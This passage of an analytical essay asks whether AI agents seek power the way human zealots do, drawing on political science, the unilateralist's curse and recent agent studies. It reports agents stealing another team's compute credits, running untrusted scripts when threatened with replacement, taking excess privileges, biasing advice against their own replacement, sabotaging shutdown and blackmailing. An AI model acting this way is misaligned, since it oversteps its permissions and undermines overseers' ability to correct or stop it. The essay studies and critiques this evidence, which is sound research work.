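Graham and Svolik also looked at a real election. The day before the 2017 election for Montana's House seat, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. He won, although many people had already voted by post.

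How readily voters punish undemocratic candidates varies between countries and between individuals. In the Friedrich Ebert Foundation's German survey, *Identity Partisanship Polarization Germany*, an average of 7.5 per cent of voters deserted a candidate they otherwise favoured when he took an undemocratic position. *The demand side of democratic backsliding* reports a similar experiment in Poland, which shows that voters' choices depend on their values as well as their fears. People with a stronger commitment to liberal democracy were more likely to punish illiberal candidates, including those of their own party.

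Some voters may not notice when a candidate breaks a democratic rule. *Party over Democracy* tested this by telling people which principle a politician from their own party had violated, such as freedom of assembly. In a representative sample of American partisans, this only slightly reduced support for undemocratic politicians, which suggests that some Americans knowingly put their party first.

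Graham and Svolik's figures may also somewhat understate how often voters would reject undemocratic candidates from their own party. Huang, Lovett and Helmke gave respondents several races to vote in at once, as Americans usually have. Respondents were then less willing to sacrifice democracy for party or policy, possibly because they could reject one undemocratic candidate and still support their party in the other races. Results from the 2022 midterm elections were consistent with this finding.

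Fear of the other party can't be the whole explanation either. *It's Not Just Trump* found that both Democrats and Republicans support violations of democratic norms more when their own party holds the presidency, which is when they should have the least to fear from their opponents. Removing a check on the president would also do the most for their policies then, so a voter who cared only about policy would follow the same pattern. Frustration with divided government may be part of the reason, though the gap between the parties was already fairly wide in 2006, when Republicans controlled the presidency and Congress.

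This evidence doesn't show that voters want their party to hold power only for the sake of its policies. They may also take pride in its victories, much like the Bolsheviks who wanted glory for the party instead of for themselves. A voter who would hate to see the other party carry out his favourite policy cares about more than policy, but these experiments seldom test for that reaction.

### From a questionnaire to a coup

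Someone who tells a researcher he would accept fewer polling stations in his opponents' districts risks nothing and harms nobody. Lenin risked prison or death, and the people who carried out his plan had to be willing to shoot. C and F in the inequality are close to zero in a survey and very large in a revolution, so we should expect many more people to approve of a small violation than to commit a large one.

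In the megastudy, support was lower for more serious acts. Participants who received no treatment averaged 26.5 out of 100 on support for undemocratic practices and 10.8 on support for political violence. Correcting participants' beliefs about opponents reduced support for undemocratic practices by about a fifth and support for violence by about a seventh. These results cannot be extended to the few people who would lead an armed rising, because such people rarely join online survey panels and would have little reason to answer honestly if they did.

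Leaders can also undermine democracy without many voters wanting them to. *Uncommon and nonpartisan* found that Americans of both parties overwhelmingly reject political violence and violations of democratic norms, even while some of their politicians were committing such violations, and concluded that politicians don't need public support to violate these norms. Svolik puts more emphasis on voters' tolerance. In *Polarization versus Democracy*, he notes that since the end of the Cold War, democracies have most often broken down because elected leaders subverted them, and argues that polarised voters failed to stop those leaders because they put party interests first.

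*Misunderstanding Democratic Backsliding* (2024) examined twelve recent cases and found that voters' anger at poor economic results explained only some of them. It attributed more of the backsliding to democracies' failure to restrain ambitious leaders. If so, the most important motives are those of a few dozen politicians whom no researcher has studied in an experiment.

A leader's reasons may differ from those of the people who let him act. Gabriel Lenz, one of Braley's co-authors, told MIT News that would-be authoritarians often accuse their opponents of breaking democratic rules. Their supporters then think the leader is only restoring fairness after others have broken the rules. A politician who loves power can therefore recruit people who don't by persuading them that the other side is about to cheat. An honest fanatic would make the same accusation, so a survey of followers would get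 the same answers for either kind of leader.

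## How often can it be true that only one faction will do?

Braley and colleagues' participants became less willing to break democratic rules once they learned they had misjudged their opponents. If zealots usually make a similar mistake when they believe they are indispensable, we can learn less from their ambition about an agent that judges its rivals accurately, because such an agent would not share that belief.

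A faction that says the cause needs it in power may mean any of three things.

| Claim | What it requires | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Only we can secure the ideal | q_other is zero | Any rival or coalition with a real chance |
| We are likelier to secure it than others are | A lead over rivals if power came peacefully | A rival that would do as well |
| We are likelier to secure it even after seizing power by force | A lead that survives the seizure | A seizure that destroys the lead |

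In a typical revolutionary speech, the speaker claims that only the party can achieve the ideal, gives evidence that it is somewhat abler than its rivals, and concludes that it should take power by force. The evidence doesn't support the conclusion. Suppose a faction would have a 0.6 chance of securing the ideal if it won an election, and its rivals would have a 0.4 chance if they won. Seizing power may drive away experienced officials, give opponents a reason to take up arms, and end the free criticism that Luxemburg thought a socialist government would need. If all this lowers the faction's chance to 0.35, it is now less likely to secure the ideal than the rivals it overthrew. The inequality should therefore use 0.35 rather than 0.6, and the harm to people in C is additional.

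The comparison also has to be with whoever would actually govern if the party didn't seize power. A party might be more capable than each of its rivals but less capable than a coalition in which it held some of the ministries.

### Counting the claimants

Suppose five rival factions share an ideal and each says that only it can achieve that ideal. At most one of them is right, so at least 80 per cent of these claims are false, and all five may be. If each says only that it is more likely to succeed than any of the others, one is right and four are wrong, unless the best are tied, in which case all five are wrong.

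An outsider who can't tell the factions apart should therefore give each claim at most a 20 per cent chance of being true. Each faction knows more about itself than an outsider does, but to get from 20 to 90 per cent it needs evidence that is 36 times as likely if its claim is true as if it is false. The other factions must also lack that evidence. A record of governing a city well might qualify, but years in prison, sincere conviction and cheering crowds don't if all five factions can point to them.

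The argument fails when the ideals differ. If one faction wants a workers' state and another wants rule by clerics, each may be right that nobody else will bring about what it wants. Five such factions could fight a civil war because each correctly believes that its ideal depends on it. An agent with an unusual goal is in the same position. Omohundro's chess robot would be right that nobody else is trying to win its games for it, so better information would not remove its reason to seek power.

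Factions with nearly the same ideal can make themselves indispensable by defining it narrowly. Several parties support "socialism", but only one supports "socialism as our party understands it". Whether such a faction should seize power then depends on how much it values its rivals' version. Suppose it values its own version at 100 and its rivals' at 90, and each side would secure its own with probability 0.6. With p at 0.5, C at 10 and F at 20 as before, the left side of the inequality is 0.5 × (60 − 54) = 3, far below the 20 on the right. If the faction regards the rivals' version as worthless, the left side is 30 and it should seize power. So a true belief that no one else will secure the exact ideal justifies very little unless the faction also counts near misses as failures, as zealots tend to do.

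### The unilateralist's curse

Factions can go wrong even when they share an ideal and none of them is vain or biased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want the common good and can each take some step alone. Each estimates the step's value and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the step is harmful, one person who overestimates its value badly enough will still take it. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few "could do little harm". Many other settlers could have done the same, and it took only one who saw no danger to start the country's plague of rabbits.

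The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions. Whoever wins an auction may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less (Armstrong 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

Suppose that seizing power has a true value of −1, and that five factions each estimate it with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A faction wrongly favours the seizure if its error is above 1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. The chance that all five avoid this mistake is 0.84⁵, or about 0.42, so at least one favours the seizure 58 per cent of the time.

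A historian need not assume a hidden appetite for power to explain a disastrous seizure of it. The faction that acts is the one with the highest estimate, and the highest of five such estimates will on average be 1.16 above the truth. Its leaders can therefore be sincere and public-spirited and still be badly wrong. Yudkowsky offered his rule against seizing power as protection against biased judgement, but the curse gives unbiased people a reason for restraint as well.

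The figures depend heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption about the estimates | One faction wrongly in favour | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and unbiased | 16% | 58% |
| All five make the same error | 16% | 16% |
| Independent, but each overrates its own seizure by 0.5 | 31% | 84% |
| Independent, unbiased and twice as accurate | 2% | 11% |

Real factions read the same newspapers and often the same theorists, so their errors are not independent, and the true figure for unbiased factions should lie between 16 and 58 per cent. Bias in their own favour raises the figure again. It falls sharply when factions judge more accurately, so wrongful seizures of this kind are evidence mainly about poorly informed agents.

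Bostrom and colleagues also assume that the step has the same value whoever takes it. That is reasonable for releasing rabbits but plainly false for seizing a state, since every faction thinks it matters greatly who governs. The 58 per cent still holds if a seizure by any of the five would be worth −1. Suppose instead that one faction is the right one and its seizure would be worth +1, while a seizure by any of the other four would do harm. In 84 per cent of cases the right faction judges that its seizure would be good, but half the time at least one of the others is ready to act too.

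Bostrom and colleagues suggest remedies that include requiring a margin of safety, holding a vote and deferring to existing laws. In their model, four agents should each act only if their estimate is above about 1, instead of above zero. This margin rarely prevents a good step that anyone can take, since at least one of five agents would still take a step worth +1 97 per cent of the time. It prevents much more good if only one faction would do good. That faction then acts 50 per cent of the time instead of 84, though the chance that a harmful one is ready falls from 50 per cent to 9.

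A majority vote among the five would wrongly approve the harmful seizure only about 3 per cent of the time, because three of them would have to make the same mistake. Bostrom and colleagues doubt whether such a vote should include someone who intends to go ahead whatever the result. The Bolsheviks treated the election of 1917 in roughly this way. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that the people able to act may be a skewed electorate, since those who thought the step was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to take it. In politics, for example, the vote on whether to have a coup would be held among the factions with private armies.

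### When abstaining is worse

A faction's belief that only it can do what is needed can still be true. The German officers who tried to kill Adolf Hitler in July 1944 could get near him and send orders to troops in Berlin, and hardly any of his other opponents could do either. In Portugal in 1974, junior officers overthrew a dictatorship that had lasted for more than forty years. Civilians had no lawful way to remove it, so waiting for a better-qualified faction would have meant waiting until the dictatorship allowed one to take power. The officers held a free election a year later, although they kept a supervisory council until 1982.

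A rule of never seizing power would have forbidden both attempts, but it would bind only the people willing to follow it. If three of the five factions adopt the rule, the chance of a wrongful seizure falls from 58 to 29 per cent. However, only factions that rejected the rule will then seize power, and those that adopted it will never seize power to undo a wrongful seizure.

Bostrom and colleagues raise a version of this objection. Much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of the others with access presumably thought it wrong to do so. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember unilateral successes better than failures, and that the curse may have helped earlier societies by offsetting their excessive deference. *The Unilateralist's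 "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, cites their concession about the historical record as a reason to reject the principle.

The reply has a point about science and whistleblowing, but seizing power is different. Ellsberg gave the public more information and left everyone free to disagree with him, whereas a faction that closes newspapers and cancels elections takes away the means of finding out that it was wrong. The Portuguese and German cases are persuasive because the existing rulers had already taken those means away. Where people can still vote a government out, q_other is rarely close to zero, and stopping a disaster seldom requires ruling afterwards. In July 1936, anarchists and police defeated the generals in Barcelona without first taking over the government.

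### The careful company at the frontier

A non-violent version of the argument is now common in the AI industry. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, believes that AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history, but builds it anyway. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have, calls this a calculated bet. The company reasons that "if powerful AI is coming regardless," it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to cede that ground" to less careful developers. Anthropic breaks no law by competing, and the power at stake is mostly influence over how a technology develops.

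In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies copy safety methods and compete for staff who care about them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in it. On this view, a leading company can influence the others more, and abstaining would not help. Anthropic warns in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks, that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

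Anthropic mostly claims to be better than other companies, not to be the only one that will do. Amodei notes that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is behind. Anthropic has not always been so careful. The critic Nathan Calvin objected to its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this better.

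On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. They reject what they call its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". The Center's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* reports that more than 1,000 people signed within days.

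Critics can grant that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals and still object that it speeds up the race by taking part. Amodei accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's strategy therefore induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of disaster would be 20 per cent without the company. If imitation of its safety practices cut that by a quarter, to 15 per cent, and the faster race then raised it by a third, the risk would return to 20 per cent, and even the most careful developer in the industry would have made no difference to it.

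Nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic in it, so the real numbers are unknown. Amodei points to choices that lost the company money, such as holding back its Mythos-class models from general release from February to June 2026 while it built stronger safeguards against hacking. Mowshowitz thinks other considerations forced the company's decision in several such cases. On the other side, Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that in February the company dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safety measures were inadequate. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment of that change, GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That would be a harm of taking part that comparing one company with another would not reveal.

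The signatories include the founder of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of more powerful systems, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster progress. They can agree that Anthropic should not have this much power while disagreeing completely about what should happen instead, so the number of signatories is little evidence for any particular alternative. Several also run AI companies, and Anthropic had about $1.5 trillion of market value that depended on its own argument.

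The unilateralist's curse gives some support to each side. If several developers judge for themselves whether the next step is safe, the most optimistic one sets the pace, as Anthropic fears. But Anthropic is also one of those developers, and it could be the one that is too confident it can build such systems safely. Rules that bind every developer would address both problems, and a company that wanted the lead purely as a means should strongly want them, because they would remove its main reason for racing. Amodei proposes legal speed limits on self-improving AI and says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, than the one that passed. Mint reports that the Center for AI Safety alleges the company tried to weaken bills in California and New York. The changes Anthropic asked legislators to make to those bills are better evidence of why it wants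 to lead than its essays are.

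## Do AI systems with ordinary goals seek power as a means?

Companies now use AI agents (language models that can run commands and use software tools) for ordinary jobs such as fixing code or managing a budget. Researchers can give an agent the same job many times and change one circumstance, which historians can't do with Lenin's seizure of power. If agents take resources or avoid shutdown when that helps with the job, and stop when it doesn't, they are behaving as if power were a means.

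### When only the forbidden step will work

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven jobs of this kind. In one, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits. The agent can scale services down and request an extension, but it also has a tool for taking another team's credits, which the rules forbid without the finance department's approval. In other jobs, the shortcut is to use an account with higher privileges, override a maintenance control or tamper with the process that will shut the machine down. The agent finds the shortcut in the files and tools, and the prompt never suggests it.

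Each model did each job three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program then checked the state of the computer, so the count didn't depend on what the models said about their motives. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, approved route open | 4 |
| Same, but with monitoring | 6 |
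| Same, but with vague rules | 14 |
| Same, but the job is critical | 4 |
| Same, but the job is critical and described in existential terms | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless for the job | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route blocked | 37 |

Blocking the approved route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while calling the job critical made no difference. The total of 86 includes 18 runs in which the rules permitted the shortcut. In the five conditions that clearly forbade it, agents took the shortcut in 54 of 1,050 runs (also 5.1 per cent). The approved route was blocked in 37 of those 54 runs.

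Three AI models reviewed the records of all 86 runs and found that in 83 the agent had taken the shortcut to finish the job. In 74 of those it had tried the approved route first, and in 69 it had opened a document setting out the rules before breaking or stretching them. In one blocked run, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short, so it took them from the other team and wrote that finance would reconcile the transfer later. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with the same shortfall, reported the problem and left the job unfinished.

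Even with the approved route blocked, agents left the shortcut alone in 82 per cent of runs. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never took it under any condition, while two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases in which an agent did. These results are some evidence that agents pursue useful means, but not that a wide range of agents do so readily. Three of the seven jobs accounted for 73 of the cases, and the effect of blocking the route may depend on how easily an agent can get round the blockage in these particular jobs.

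### How far the likeness to zealots goes

Zealots also argue that seizing power is necessary. In the earlier inequality, blocking an AI system's approved route to its goal is like a zealot learning that the rival parties are hopeless, because in both cases the goal now fails if the agent doesn't take power.

The inequality also explains why the job's importance had no effect. When the approved route was open, agents completed 98.9 per cent of the jobs, so the shortcut could hardly improve their chances. This means q_us and q_other were almost equal, and no increase in V would make the shortcut worth taking. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues never tested a critical job with a blocked route, which is the zealot's situation, so their result doesn't show that importance is irrelevant there.

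TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes a test by the company AE Studio that came closer to that combination. Coding agents had to repair a pricing service while guarding a secret token. An online forum contained the solution, but to get in they had to hand over the token and run an untrusted script. Of the agents told that this was their last attempt and that they would be replaced if they failed, 34 per cent ran the script, compared with 19 per cent of the others. Pressure may therefore matter more once an agent is stuck. But the threat made both success more important and the agent's own survival less certain, so the test can't separate the effects of the two.

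These agents differ from zealots in several ways. A revolutionary believes that only his party can do the work, whereas the agents found that only one action would achieve their goal. They had no rivals to compare themselves with and no reason to stop anyone else from doing the job. The action was also really necessary, because the experimenters had set up the task that way, whereas Lenin's low opinion of other socialists was a prediction he never had to test.

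The goal also came from the user, and an agent can hand a user's job back. In a follow-up on three jobs with a blocked route, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When they had an approved way to report that they were stuck, they took the shortcut in only 4 of 18, and a reminder to report obstacles worked equally well. Few revolutionaries would have called off a rising because they were given a way to report obstacles. Models acting on values of their own may be a closer parallel. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found that some models overrode their operators on moral grounds in simulations designed to bring out failures.

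### More power than the job needs

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) counted an agent as seeking power only if it acquired resources, evaded oversight or resisted termination beyond what its task required. For example, an agent asked to create a user account with limited rights might also give itself permanent control of the machine.

Seven models each did ten tasks in a row as the administrator of a Linux computer. Each model repeated the sequence ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. An AI judge flagged 51 tasks, or 1.8 per cent, and human reviewers upheld 40 of these. After correction for the judge's errors, the rate ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

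In two of the conditions, the researchers warned the agent that they would terminate it if fewer than 70 per cent of its tests passed. If agents valued survival highly, this should have increased power-seeking. But the judge flagged only 1 per cent of tasks when the threat was the only change, compared with 2 per cent in the baseline. The clearest response came from Claude Opus 4.6, which noticed that its score had fallen to 69 per cent and openly tried to avoid termination by repairing earlier failures.

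The low rates follow partly from the definition, which excluded power that a task required, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found most of their cases when routes were blocked. Azarm and colleagues did find more power-seeking when agents struggled. The judge flagged 8.7 per cent of tasks that took 16 to 20 steps, but only 1 per cent of those that took five or fewer.

Some of those cases probably resulted from confusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro could see the names of later tasks and sometimes began them before anyone had assigned them, guessing what they involved. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the only judge, so it assessed its own behaviour as well as that of the other models. The judge flagged every run in a check where the prompt openly told the agent to seek power, but subtle cases are harder to spot. The human reviewers read only a sample of the tasks it had passed as harmless. With so few positive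 cases, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of the threat.

### Does it matter whether the action works?

In *Instrumental Choices*, agents took a permitted shortcut in 17 runs, but making the shortcut useless cut that to 1, as we would expect if they took it only as a means to a goal.

A much larger study, *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), gives this explanation less support. It collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces. In one, the model decides which messages a chief executive sees, and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the model. The researchers varied twelve features of these situations independently. Six were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent that reasons from ends to means. These included whether the model had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with what people wanted, whether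 anyone was threatening to replace the model, and whether misbehaving would achieve anything. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text and instructions to act independently.

The strategic and non-strategic features explained the models' misbehaviour about equally well. Giving a model a goal, or creating a conflict with people, increased misbehaviour in 92 per cent of the cases where it had a clear effect. But whether misbehaving would work made little difference, which Järviniemi and colleagues take as some evidence that consequences do not strongly drive the models' misbehaviour. Strategic features did not become more important overall in more capable models, although those models tended to react more to conflicts between their goals and people's.

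The two studies may disagree because they presented the facts differently. Järviniemi and colleagues often described threats and conflicts over several paragraphs but gave subtler hints about whether an action would work, and the models may have missed those hints. An agent at a terminal can more easily find out what a shortcut does. The workplace scenarios were also unusual. The first versions produced almost no misbehaviour, and the researchers revised them until some appeared. They took care not to favour any one feature, but the results may not carry over to ordinary use.

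### Making way for a better successor

One test of a leader's motives was whether he would step aside for an abler ally. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models a similar test in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They told each model that it was the software a company was using, showed it test scores on which a possible replacement did slightly better, and asked whether the company should switch. Then they showed it the same scores but said it was the replacement. If a model's advice depended only on performance, it would be the same both times.

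Thirteen of the 23 models changed their advice to suit their own role in more than 40 per cent of 1,000 scenarios. The rate was 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4 Fast and 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many models cited integration risks and switching costs that nobody had mentioned when they were the software in use, but dismissed the same costs when they were the replacement. Models asked to compare the two systems as outsiders gave answers closer to those they gave as the replacement, so most of the bias came from models resisting removal when they were already in use.

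This is poor evidence that survival was a means to the company's goals, since a better replacement would have served those goals. The behaviour looks more like that of a leader with an unrecognised disposition, who finds reasons why his ally is unsuitable. Switching on step-by-step reasoning also cut the share of scenarios in which the model Qwen3-8B reversed itself from 85.6 to 41.6 per cent. If models were working out that survival would help them achieve their goals, more reasoning should probably have increased the bias.

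The models may also have been arguing for their assigned side, as a lawyer would, because the prompt told each one which system it was and asked about "your system". Instructing one Qwen model to accept replacement cut its rate from 76.6 to 32.1 per cent, which suggests that much of the behaviour depended on how it understood its role. A low rate is also ambiguous. When Migliarini and colleagues used real models' published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced even by some weaker models, so it may have been deferring to any challenger instead of weighing the evidence.

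### Resistance or unclear orders?

In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that some models sabotaged their own shutdown to finish a set of maths problems. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda objected that the models may not have known which instruction took priority, because the user had told them to solve the problems and shutting down would prevent that.

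In a similar test, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in 84 per cent of 1,000 runs when its instructions said that it must comply with a shutdown. When the instructions added that shutdown took priority over everything else, it complied every time, even after learning that it would be wiped and replaced. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied fully with the clearer instructions. In another version, the shutdown order arrived after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models always complied.

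These results fit the idea that survival was a means, and they are strong evidence that it was not an overriding final goal in this test. The models stopped resisting once they had finished their task, as LeCun predicted for the coffee robot.

In the discussion below the write-up, a reader argued that noticing that shutdown would prevent you from finishing a task is instrumental reasoning, and that obeying a clearer order shows only that the model gives instructions more weight. One of the investigators replied that the results showed at most a narrow form of instrumental convergence, tied to one task, and not a general tendency towards self-preservation. The narrow form is the relevant one for the comparison with zealots, because it ties self-preservation to a particular goal.

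Later studies tried to remove the ambiguity. *Instrumental Choices* put written rules in the agent's files and tested vague rules separately. Vague rules raised the number of shortcuts from 4 to 14, so ambiguity causes some misconduct. But it can't explain the 37 cases in which the rules were clear and the approved route was blocked.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) addressed a different uncertainty, whether an order to stop is genuine. An agent may reasonably suspect that an attacker sent the order. For that reason, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected most emergency orders to abandon its work in *SysAdmin*, even though they contained the correct code. Biyani and colleagues therefore let agents check an order's digital signature. They inserted stop orders into records of partly finished programming work and collected 63,000 responses from seven models.

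When the agents could use a signature system to check who had given an order, they failed to comply with between 0.8 and 3.6 per cent of orders, depending on the type of work. Without the system, the rates were usually much higher. On one set of tasks, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply 47.5 per cent of the time without it and 11.7 per cent with it. Much of the apparent resistance was therefore probably uncertainty about who was giving the order.

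In records of real developers' work, about 61 per cent of the failures to comply with an order to stop came after the agent had confirmed that the order was genuine. About a quarter of the explanations in those cases were that the task came first. A further 18.5 per cent came from agents that agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, which may have been a mistake. Biyani and colleagues tested only goals that the prompt supplied. Their test would also have counted an agent as fully obedient if it had prevented its operator from ever sending an order.

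### Copying people

Language models may also learn to seek power from human writing. Stuart Russell argues in Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* that systems trained to imitate people are likely to acquire people's objectives, including staying alive and gaining power. If he is right, a model that resists shutdown may have learned from people to value survival, whereas the robot in his coffee example resists only because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

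Some evidence supports a role for imitation. Anthropic researchers linked blackmail by agents under threat to internet stories about AI systems that protect themselves, according to The News International's *Anthropic paper reveals Sci-Fi’s role in AI self-preservation behaviors*. Conventional training reduced the misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent, while training on invented stories about ethical AI cut it by a factor of three or more. In University of California experiments, models acted to preserve other models, and the researchers suggested that the models might be copying people's concern for one another (Fortune, 2026). Protecting other models goes beyond self-preservation, and it may not serve the model's task.

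Imitation and instrumental reasoning can also work together. A model that has read many accounts of people taking what they need for a task may have learned both the habit and the reasoning behind it. A model that had learned only the habit should often take useless shortcuts and be strongly influenced by dramatic language. In *Instrumental Choices*, agents almost never took useless shortcuts and did not react to existential language. In the simulated workplaces, usefulness had only a small effect, which fits imitation better. Whether a model imitates stories or reasons about the task may well depend on whether the scenario reads like a story or like work.

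Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, examined whether training that rewards results strengthens instrumental reasoning. They followed one small model, OLMo-3-7B, through its training, using 76 written scenarios about shutdown, deception and similar subjects. After the model had learned from example answers, 25 per cent of its responses showed instrumental reasoning. This rose to 46.1 per cent early in the stage that rewarded correct answers, then fell to 11.8 per cent by the end. Two AI judges agreed on only 55 per cent of the responses at the peak, so the exact peak figure is uncertain. The training also rewarded problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where money or access is little help. Training on long jobs that require resources might have a different effect.

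### Knowing that it is a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or may treat the obstacle as a puzzle to solve. Gemini 2.5 Pro seems sometimes to have treated the shutdown test as a puzzle. In the version that warned it to comply, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 89 per cent of its failures. In the replacement test, by contrast, telling a reasoning version of Qwen that it was in an evaluation lowered its bias from 33.2 to 19.7 per cent.

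Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs that the agent suspected a test in only 11 of their 1,680 runs, and it took the shortcut in one of those. But a model can suspect a test without writing that down. To address this, Biyani and colleagues used real developers' sessions, which AI judges found about as convincing as genuine use. Three of the seven models still sometimes failed to comply in these sessions.

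In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 earlier studies and judged that none gave strong grounds for predicting behaviour in real use. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the level of risk. The systems they covered date from mid-2025 or earlier, and agents have since caused trouble outside tests. TechRadar reports that OpenAI agents built unauthorised forums, stole credentials and eventually broke into the AI company Hugging Face. That incident shows that agents can take far more than 500 credits, but it had no matched conditions to compare, so it is much harder to tell why they did so.

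## How far does the human record support the prediction about AI?

In experiments, today's AI agents sometimes take forbidden shortcuts when they are stuck, but none of the systems tested could have taken over a country. The prediction that more capable systems might do so rests largely on general arguments about goals and means, some of which are now mathematical theorems. If the theorems cover nearly any agent with goals, the zealot is an example of a rule that also applies to machines. But if they hold only under special conditions, the comparison depends on whether zealots meet those conditions and whether AI systems will.

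### Keeping options open

The best-known theorem comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which studies an agent that always makes the best possible choices for its goal. In a simplified version of the paper's main example, the agent can shut itself down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right, and it can't undo the choice. The left room has one place where it can stay, and the right room has two.

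Suppose the agent cares only about where it ends up, and the four possible final places, including shutdown, are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 to it in some order. Shutdown is worth the most in 6 of the 24 possible orders, so the agent shuts itself down in a quarter of cases. It goes left in another quarter and right in the remaining half. Someone who knew nothing about its goal should therefore expect it to avoid shutdown, even though nobody designed it to fear death.

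Turner and colleagues generalise this by taking any goal and considering every way of reassigning its values to different states. At least as many of the resulting goals favour the option with more possibilities as favour the one with fewer. The proof pairs each goal that makes the agent go left with one that makes it go right, by swapping the values of the places on the left with those of matching places on the right. The right room also has a place with no match, so some goals that favour going right have no partner.

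Turner and colleagues proved that at least half of the reassignments in this example favour avoiding shutdown. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raised that to at least three quarters. They suggest that perhaps only one goal in a million would make it best for Pac-Man, in the video game, to die immediately, since a living Pac-Man can still reach thousands of situations.

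Turner and colleagues measure the power of a position by how well an agent could do from it, averaged over many goals. If each possible future has a random value between 0 and 1, a position with only one future is worth 0.5 on average. A choice between two futures is worth about 0.67, because the agent can take the better one, and a choice between n futures is worth n/(n + 1). The gains shrink quickly, from 0.17 for the second future to 0.009 for the tenth. The agent therefore has a good reason to stay alive and keep some options, but much less reason to pursue the last few.

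Power here includes what a person gains by saving money or learning a language. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet understand when agents that seek power would disempower others. They also assume an agent that sees everything relevant and chooses perfectly, though real systems rarely learn to act perfectly. Turner and Tadepalli extended the result to many less capable kinds of decision-maker, as long as changing the goal can redirect what the agent does. But designers try to choose good goals, so the goals of real systems are not drawn at random from all possible goals.

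### Which position gives more power?

Tarsney makes fewer assumptions about what agents want. His agents can rank final outcomes in any way, and they choose whatever gives them the best result on average. A position confers more power if it lets the agent choose from a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes. For example, a party that can only campaign might be able to set the chance of a republic anywhere from 10 to 30 per cent. If a cabinet seat would widen that range to 10 to 50 per cent, it gives the party more power, even if the party turns out to want a monarchy.

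Tarsney then asks what an agent with randomly drawn goals would choose. "Randomly drawn" means that no outcome is favored in advance, every ranking is possible, and the agent is not indifferent to everything. The answer depends on exactly what "wider" means.

| How the stronger position compares with the weaker one | What an agent with random goals does |
|---|---|
| It offers every set of probabilities that the weaker one does, and more | Is more likely to choose it, but might not |
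| It lets the agent improve on anything the weaker one offers, whatever its goal | Chooses it with probability 1 |
| It offers a wider range, but only after some outcomes trade places | Is at least as likely to choose it |
| After such a trade, it lets the agent improve on anything the weaker one offers | Is more likely to choose it, but might not |

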